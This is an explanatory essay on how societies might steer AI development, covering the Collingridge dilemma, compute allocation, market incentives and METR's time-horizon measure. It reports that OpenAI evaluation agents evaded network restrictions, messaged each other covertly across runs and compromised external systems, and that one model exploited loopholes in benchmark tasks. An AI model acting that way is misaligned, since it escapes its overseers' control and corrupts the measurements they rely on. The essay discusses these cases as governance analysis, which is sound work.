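# Steering the direction of AI development by shared values: what has to be visible, who decides, and what can be changed

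## What it means to steer the direction of AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of building computer systems that can write, reason, program and operate other software. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do the most advanced work. They are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Steering the direction of AI development means influencing what these companies build, how fast, and on what terms. Many people think societies should do some of this steering, because AI affects people who never bought it and had no say in its design.

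Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's output is close to what they want. Training takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers also need compute to run finished models and test research ideas, so how a company divides its compute is a fair guide to its priorities. Many recent models work as agents, which means they are given a goal and take many steps towards it, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders have no ordinary way of noticing this internal deployment.

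### The five parts of direction

*Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (Stirling, 2024) argues that innovation is like a vector in a space with many dimensions, with both a size and a direction. The paper objects to describing technology as if it could only move forward along one road, which is how people usually describe AI. A league table of test scores gives only the size. For AI, it helps to break the direction into five parts.

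| Part | What it settles | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities | What the systems can do | A company can build agents that take over a whole job, or tools that help a person do it. |
| Order | What comes first | A developer can let agents work unsupervised for days before it has a reliable way to monitor them, or only afterwards. |
| Pace | How fast abilities grow | A developer can train a stronger model every few months, or spend a year testing the last one first. |
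| Uses | What people do with the systems | The same model can tutor a pupil or look for weak points in a power company's software. |
| Control | Who can change or stop the systems | A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone with enough compute run and alter it. A developer that keeps them can withdraw the model. |

(Pace is strictly a matter of size in Stirling's terms. It belongs on the list because people need time to study one set of abilities before the next arrives.)

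AI's uses, its abilities and the pace of its development can change separately. A law against using AI to screen job applicants changes one use without changing the abilities or the pace. If every developer slowed down, the pace would change, but they might all reach the same outcome a few years later.

Stirling also distinguishes driving innovation along a given path from steering it among several. A government that pays for data centres to keep its own companies ahead is driving innovation, but it would be steering if it first asked which AI abilities it wanted the data centres for. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, Stirling complained that debate about technology shrinks to "yes or no?", "how much?", "how fast?" and "who leads?". Much of the debate about AI fits this description, including much of the debate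 about slowing it down.

### Why facts about a model are not facts about direction

Suppose a developer publishes everything about a model on the day of release, including its test results, known faults, training data, and safeguards. Readers would learn what one system could do in the past, but not what the company is training now, which abilities it wants next, how it divides its compute, or what its own staff are already using. Reports from every developer on every released model would help readers extrapolate from past trends, but readers would still have to guess at the companies' plans.

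A release also comes late in development. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier decisions it lists include which training environments a company filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. The paper reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A complete report on the products OpenAI was selling at the time would not have covered any of this.

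Transparency of direction means that outsiders can learn where AI development as a whole is heading. A developer could contribute to this without giving away its designs, for example by publishing the share of its compute that goes to safety research or the date it began using a new model internally.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who can see the full direction of AI development may not know what to do about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it to avoid them. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time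 these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment: to change one developed technology, people have to change many others that depend on it.

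Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. A technology's effects are hard to know early on partly because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, they become visible only as people put the technology into products, spread it and build it into social and economic life. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely. It also describes what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Developers now use AI to build AI, which leaves even less time for checking.

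Collingridge studied entrenchment in cases such as system-built tower blocks, nuclear power and the US space shuttle, and identified some signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Frontier AI shows most of these. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. Competition adds to the rigidity. Collingridge thought that rivals who all believe in the same future compete to reach it first and stop exploring others.

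Collingridge also described a trap, the "hedging circle". Energy planners assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and built power stations to match. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand grew and the forecast looked right. Throughout, cheaper alternatives such as energy efficiency seemed risky. It is easy to imagine the same trap with data centres.

A developer can retrain an AI model, or withdraw one that runs on its own computers, far faster than anyone can rebuild a tower block or a reactor. The things that become hard to change in AI are mostly outside the model: the data centres, the long contracts, and the hospitals and offices that have reorganised their work around a system.

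### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge argued that people should assume they will make mistakes and prefer decisions they can correct, rather than expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and its consequences are small and can be undone quickly. He therefore advised keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, choosing low fixed costs where nobody knows how serious an error would be, and continuing to monitor a technology after it has become established. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, points out that Collingridge never claimed it was insurmountable.

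Applied to AI, this advice means that a hospital that hands its scheduling to an AI system would keep some staff who can still do it. A government would avoid depending on one supplier. A developer would widen an agent's permissions a step at a time, keep records of what the agent does, and practise switching it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a stop mechanism that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, and call an untested one "a claim, not a fact". Irreversible decisions need the most caution. These include publishing the weights of a powerful model, because nobody can recall the copies.

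By this standard, the OpenAI incident went badly. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until after an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

Croy raised probably the best objection to Collingridge's remedy. Correctability costs money, in monitoring, spare capacity and slower progress. Deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge says nobody can do early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy thinks most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that it is enough for some of the paths under development to be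 correctable.

The first part of this is right, but it applies less strongly to AI in 2026 than to the car in 1908. Developers have already watched agents break out of test environments, so they have some evidence to justify spending money on monitoring and tested shutdowns. The second part is harder to accept. If one uncorrectable path could do irreversible damage to everyone, it would matter little that other companies had chosen correctable ones.

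### Can anyone choose the direction?

Steering AI development assumes that people could choose a different direction. Technological determinists doubt this because they think technology develops by its own logic and societies mostly adapt. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs. They argue that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a ship's captain, and will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now.

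Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies after about ten thousand years apart. They argue that AI follows the same pattern because enough compute to train a model at GPT-4's level first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

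They also address the counterexample of nuclear power. The United States held it back, they say, because coal and gas could do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. AI that can do any job would be like the weapons in this respect. They treat human cloning as a real but weak exception, since any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear.

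Scholars who study the social shaping of technology disagree. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* describes the view that social choices influence innovation at every point and shape the finished technology. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies that took surprisingly different technical paths, as evidence that more paths were open than people tend to assume. Drago's *Technocalvinism* responds directly to Mechanize, arguing that people can still advance some technologies ahead of others, a strategy known as differential technological development.

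Of the five parts of direction, this disagreement is about abilities and, more loosely, order. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that someone will soon develop an ability once it comes within reach, but it is much weaker evidence about control and uses. Somebody was going to patent the telephone in 1876, and it still mattered that Bell got the patent and Gray did not. Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, so even on their view the pace and the uses stay partly open. They see little value in delay because they think full automation is desirable. (They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion; the essay ends by recruiting software engineers.) But the Collingridge dilemma is a problem of timing, so delay is valuable if people use it to learn what the effects will be.

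### Technology assessment and responsible innovation

People have tried to use whatever choice remains in two ways. Technology assessment is the organised study of how a technology may affect society, usually to inform the people who make decisions about it. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. A later branch, constructive technology assessment, involves developers, regulators and critics while the design can still change.

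Responsible innovation is a broader idea, which *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) divides into four dimensions. Anticipation means exploring possible effects without pretending to predict them. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders question their own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means involving the public and others with a stake. Responsiveness is the capacity to "change shape or direction in response to stakeholder and public values". A stakeholder here is anyone who can affect the technology or is affected by it, including people who never use it.

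Genus and Stirling worry that responsible innovation in practice deals with how to follow a path that powerful interests have already chosen, and neglects the choice of path. They find that public engagement happens at the margins, while the important commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. Something similar can happen with AI. In September 2026 Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. One of its requirements is that the models never resist correction or shutdown. Comments on such a code may well improve how the models behave, but they are unlikely to change which models Microsoft builds next.

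Genus and Stirling point out a related gap in Collingridge's own work, which offers no method for deciding who counts as affected by a technology or for giving those people influence over the decision.

### Four conditions for steering

Collingridge's two requirements, knowing about the harm and being able to change the technology, each contain a second one. To know that an effect is harmful, people need facts about where development is going and also a standard for calling something a harm. To change the technology, somebody needs the authority to order a change, and the order has to take effect while it can still make a difference. Steering by shared values therefore has four conditions:

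1. Someone can see the direction.
2. People can judge it by shared values, meaning aims that those who disagree about much else accept as grounds for public decisions.
3. Someone with legitimate authority can decide.
4. The decision can take effect in time and at a bearable cost.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give a similar list of what it takes to control an AI system. It must be technically possible to stop the system, and identifiable people must have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Independence protects the people who judge, but it doesn't settle which values they should judge by. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists five elements in *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025): guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. These cover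 sight and judgement well, but Perset and colleagues largely assume that some regulator has the power to act on what it learns.

The OpenAI incident shows what happens when a developer can't see clearly what it is overseeing. OpenAI had full authority over its own evaluations and could have halted them on any day in May or June. Its engineers had seen part of the evidence but did not understand it, so the authority was of little use to them until July.

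A failure of judgement is harder to spot, because the steering appears to work. Genus and Stirling describe European innovation policies that counted the jobs an innovation would create but did not compare them with the jobs the same money would create elsewhere. A health ministry could make a similar mistake with AI. It might know what developers can offer, have the budget and act quickly, and choose systems by the staff hours they save. If patients and nurses care more about time spent with another person, the ministry will have steered efficiently towards something they did not want. It is uncertain how far any society can meet this condition. Collingridge hoped opposing experts could find common ground in "background values", but later scholars have replied that people dispute those values too.

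In September 2026, no one had the authority to slow AI development as a whole. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI companies needed to raise the abilities of their best models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Both had an excellent view of where development was heading and thought it was moving too fast, but each could slow only his own company. Independent evaluators could inspect and warn but could not stop anything, and governments could regulate only within their own borders.

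The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because the software spread too quickly. Officials knew what the software did and thought its spread was dangerous, though the public probably did not agree. They used their legal powers to class strong encryption as a munition, which put its export under government control. Barnett and colleagues recount that the effort collapsed within five years, as the software spread worldwide over the Internet. An order to withdraw an AI model would fail in the same way if its developer had already published the weights, because copies would keep running on other people's computers even if the developer obeyed at once.

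## Who and what decides the direction now

Investors, customers, company leaders, researchers and governments each make narrow decisions, such as what to buy or which experiment to run, and together these decisions set the direction of AI development. No single person or body decides it. The development of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, is one example.

Companies have built AI coding products without anyone having to ask whether programming was the ability societies most needed AI to have. Programmers are expensive, so businesses will pay a lot for a system that does part of their work. A computer can also run code and check whether it works, which makes it easier for developers to train models by trial and error. In *AI*, a newsletter issue on Anthropic's finances, Parekh (2026) credits Claude Code and Claude Cowork with raising the company's quarterly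 revenue from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion by the middle of 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company soon followed with rival products. Revenue from coding products pays for more compute, and so for better coding agents.

### Investors, customers and contracts

In October 2026 Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public. According to an earlier draft of the prospectus, the company must pay about 80% of its $518 billion in computing commitments regardless of how much computing it uses (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). By the final filing, total commitments were about $800 billion. To meet them, the company needs a lot of revenue soon, which favours developing abilities that businesses already want to buy.

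A few outsiders have a lot of influence over such a company without running it. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers can leave when they like. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each an investor, supplier, distributor and competitor, and Anthropic concedes that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

Shareholders have less formal power at Anthropic than at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI so that Anthropic doesn't lose to its rivals. If that reading is right, the founders are still under competitive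 pressure despite their voting control.

### How company leaders divide compute and staff

Company leaders choose between lines of research largely by deciding how much compute each one gets. They also divide compute between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models for users. The table shows the shares of the compute bill that go to R&D and inference.

| Developer and period | R&D | Serving users |
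| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% ($5 billion) | about 26% ($1.8 billion) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% ($4.1 billion) | about 40% ($2.7 billion) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than half | less than a third |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | about 79% ($142 million) | about 21% ($38 million) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | about 95% ($183 million) | about 5% ($9 million) |

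The 2026 figures come from Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The others come from the research group Epoch AI, including its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their spending when they sold shares. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures for 2024 and 2025 are rougher because they rest on press reports. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company spread its research costs over in its accounts. The Anthropic estimate has held up fairly well, since it implies $6.8 billion of compute in 2025 and the prospectus gave $7.33 billion.

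AI companies use most of their R&D compute for experiments, generating training data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs of released models at 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Companies learn which ideas to pursue from the rest of this work, and outsiders see almost none of it.

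AI that helps with research gives leaders a reason to spend more on R&D. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and labour includes work by AI. In this model, quadrupling the labour makes an extra unit of compute about 2.1 times as productive, because there are more ideas to test. Anthropic's figures fit this, since the share of its compute that serves users fell while its revenue soared. OpenAI's share rose between 2024 and 2025, so other factors clearly matter too.

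Figures for safety are much scarcer. Anthropic published some in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that during one week that month, safety work used about 6% of the company's R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12%. If that week was typical, safety got between 3% and 6% of Anthropic's total compute. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that the share does not measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

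The share also depends on what a company counts as safety. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. A company that counted this monitoring as safety work would look far more careful than one that counted only safety research.

There seem to be no comparable public figures for the share of compute that goes to safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. No frontier developer seems to publish how its staff divide between products, research and safety, and Epoch AI could not even separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Companies' promises are a poor substitute for such figures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, that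 OpenAI had not kept the pledge and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute.

### Competition and benchmarks

A developer that stands still loses its advantage quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a personal computer matched frontier abilities in less than a year, which pushes companies to keep building better models or find some other way to stand out. Competition can also affect technical choices. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it decided against a larger effort because the market would not wait. Even leaders who want to slow down face this pressure: in the same month as Amodei's call for a slower pace, Anthropic launched a new model to compete with OpenAI's. (A later section deals with how rivals might slow down together.)

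Companies and researchers judge who is ahead largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A benchmark turns a vague aim into a number people can work to raise, so whoever designs a popular one has some influence over what gets built. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) complains that the field optimises for "artificial metrics of human replication" and neglects systems that help people do more. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the field's main goal. AGI usually means AI that can do most things people can, but researchers disagree about what would count and whether it is worth aiming for.

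Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to mark. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Part of this gap probably has a technical cause, since checkable tasks make better training material. But a company that wants a high score soon also has little reason to work on anything a benchmark can't measure, such as whether an AI tutor leaves pupils more curious.

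### What researchers choose to study

To find out what AI researchers value, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published around 2008 and 2018. Researchers mostly justified their work by its performance, efficiency, novelty and how well a method generalised to new data. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Ties to large technology companies grew a great deal between the two periods. The sample is old, and one of the conferences began asking for statements about social impact in 2020, so the 1% is probably out of date.

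Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort a large collection of AI preprints by topic and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and leaned towards deep learning, the approach behind today's models, which needs large amounts of data and computing power. Company researchers did less work on other methods, on ethics and on applications such as health. The study describes the field before ChatGPT and can't settle whether the narrowing was a mistake, and deep learning did turn out to work extremely well. But it does show that companies' choices spread to people who don't work for them.

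Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked the same question about safety research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. One neglected topic was the safety of many AI agents acting together, and they did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study it. The OpenAI incident two years later involved such a group of agents. The count covers only published papers, so the companies may have been doing more privately.

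Researchers can also refuse work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, which led Google not to renew its contract. Other companies, including Palantir, took on the work, so the Pentagon still got its system.

### What governments encourage

Governments influenced the direction of AI long before they had explicit AI policies. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) points out that US government money supported the Google founders' graduate research and the work that led to Siri. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a driverless-car competition that helped attract large-scale corporate investment to the area. Patent law, research tax credits and even the minimum wage also have an influence, because they affect what is profitable to automate.

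Recent national strategies address different parts of direction. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is mostly about building faster than rivals, which in Stirling's terms is driving innovation more than steering it. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is more specific about uses, and aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Governments also buy AI and have views about what they buy. After a dispute over how the US government could use Anthropic's tools, the Pentagon blacklisted the company until a federal judge blocked the move in August 2026.

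### Why innovation follows the market

Economists have a theory of how such pressures combine, called directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu set out the standard version in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Suppose inventors can improve technology for either of two inputs to production, A and B, such as skilled and unskilled labour. The model gives the relative profit from the two kinds of invention as:

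profit from A ÷ profit from B = (price of A's product ÷ price of B's product)^(1/β) × (amount of A ÷ amount of B)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the input itself, as opposed to the machines used with it, contributes to output. The formula combines two opposing effects: scarce things fetch high prices, which attracts inventors (the price effect), but a plentiful input means more buyers for any invention that works with it (the market size effect). If β is one half, A is twice as plentiful as B, and A's product is 20% cheaper than B's, the ratio is 0.8² × 2 = 1.28, so inventors work on A. If A's product is 40% cheaper, the ratio is 0.6² × 2 = 0.72, so they work on B. In general, the market size effect outweighs the price effect when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

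Acemoglu added a third influence, what people have already built. If past inventions of one kind make the next one cheaper, an early lead can sustain itself. This applies strongly to AI. Developers already have the chips, code and trained staff for large neural networks, so a rival approach has to beat a method with a decade of investment behind it.

There is decent evidence for the market size effect outside AI. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the US population to predict which drug markets would grow, and found that companies brought out many more new drugs for those markets. Coding agents look like an example of the same effect, over months instead of decades.

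### Where profit and social value part

Market size measures what people can pay, so an AI tool for corporate lawyers can attract more investment than one for rural clinics, even if the clinics' tool would save many lives. A company also doesn't pay for most of the harm its systems do to people who aren't its customers. It earns only part of the value of a safety discovery that rivals can copy, so it has less reason than society to look for one.

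Automation adds a less obvious gap between what benefits a firm and what benefits society. Suppose a firm pays someone $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $45,000, so the firm gains $5,000 by switching. If the worker's next job produces only $30,000 of value, and the price of the AI reflects the real resources it uses, society has spent $45,000 to free up $30,000 of work, a loss of $15,000. Switching still makes sense for the firm because it compares the AI's price with the worker's wage, not with what the worker could produce elsewhere.

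Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that automation displaces people from tasks, but technology also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage, as computers did with programming. They estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the reduction from displacement grew to 0.70% a year, while the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but not good enough to make everyone much richer.

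Other economists doubt that anyone can sort inventions this neatly in advance. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating one person's task often helps someone else. Satellite navigation took over a skill that London taxi drivers spent years learning, and it let many more people earn a living by driving. A policy against automating skilled work could have kept those people out of the job. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are also indirect. They inferred displacement and new tasks from changes in labour's share of income within industries, and that share can change for other reasons, such as companies gaining market power.

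These objections are strong against approving or rejecting inventions one by one, but much weaker as a defence of the current direction. If nobody can tell in advance which AI systems will help workers, the companies choosing them can't either. And the gap between the firm's $5,000 gain and society's $15,000 loss exists whether or not anyone can classify inventions.

### Do the laboratories decide?

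People who agree about these pressures can still disagree about where the important decisions are made. Many think they are made in the laboratories. Siddarth and colleagues object that the dominant vision of AI concentrates decisions in an "engineering elite". Many AI executives, who view that vision more favorably, also expect progress in the laboratories to transform society within a few years. On this view, anyone who wants to steer AI development has to influence a handful of companies, mostly before they train or release a system. That means watching compute allocation and internal research plans, and there may not be much time.

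Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the second half of this. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan had developed this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful next step is to ask how regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe. They want institutions to reform, and say the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

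This lets far more people influence the direction of AI. Hospitals, courts, schools, insurers and professional bodies all decide how to use AI, and they can correct many of their decisions later. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. They also think that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its mistaken assumption that whatever comes out of a laboratory will sweep through society unless someone stops it there.

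The two views are partly about different decisions. Laboratories mostly decide which abilities to develop and in what order, while organisations elsewhere decide most uses. The two groups also affect each other through revenue. When offices bought coding agents, they helped decide what developers built next. The two views do conflict over harm that doesn't depend on anyone adopting AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for comparisons with ordinary technology, and that this makes work on governance and alignment urgent.

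The OpenAI incident supports the laboratory side. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having to adopt the agents or even know about them. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that better defences at Hugging Face would have limited the damage, and that defenders need those whatever any one laboratory does. But defenders have to know roughly what to defend against, and in July 2026 OpenAI had the best evidence about that.

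## How policymakers learn where AI is heading

Legislators rarely see inside an AI company. Most of what they know about where AI is heading comes from outsiders who test released models, estimate the computing power behind them and project the results forward. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public must understand the "likely future trajectory of frontier AI", not just facts about specific risks and incidents, to have a meaningful voice in how it develops.

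### METR's time horizon

The best-known outside measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on work that takes a skilled person two hours. (This is not how long the model can run by itself. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.)

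METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times.
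4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. If k is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

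In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

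METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks, as it had for the long tasks in its earlier set. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. With so few long tasks, the results for strong models are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

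Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three possible estimates of its horizon: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of them robust.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

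### Extrapolating the trend

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. The simplest extrapolation assumes steady doubling:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time in days)

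Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for time horizons, which differ mainly in the year the trend starts.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 71 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours |
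| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

The two-year forecasts are a little under two 40-hour weeks of work, a little over six weeks, and 39 weeks. Someone planning for the shortest might worry about agents that can finish a small software project. The longest is most of a year's work. A year later, METR's figure was about one working week, close to the middle row, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

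Forecasts diverge quickly when they assume even slightly different growth rates. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, it reaches about 4,060 hours after two years with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 2,560 hours with a doubling time of four months.

Forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and the working-week figure in November was at about her 80th percentile. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon just over a quarter as long.

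### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because weak models score near zero on them and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by putting many benchmarks on a single scale, so that people can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An exam board can compare pupils who sat different exams in a similar way, provided enough of the exams overlap.

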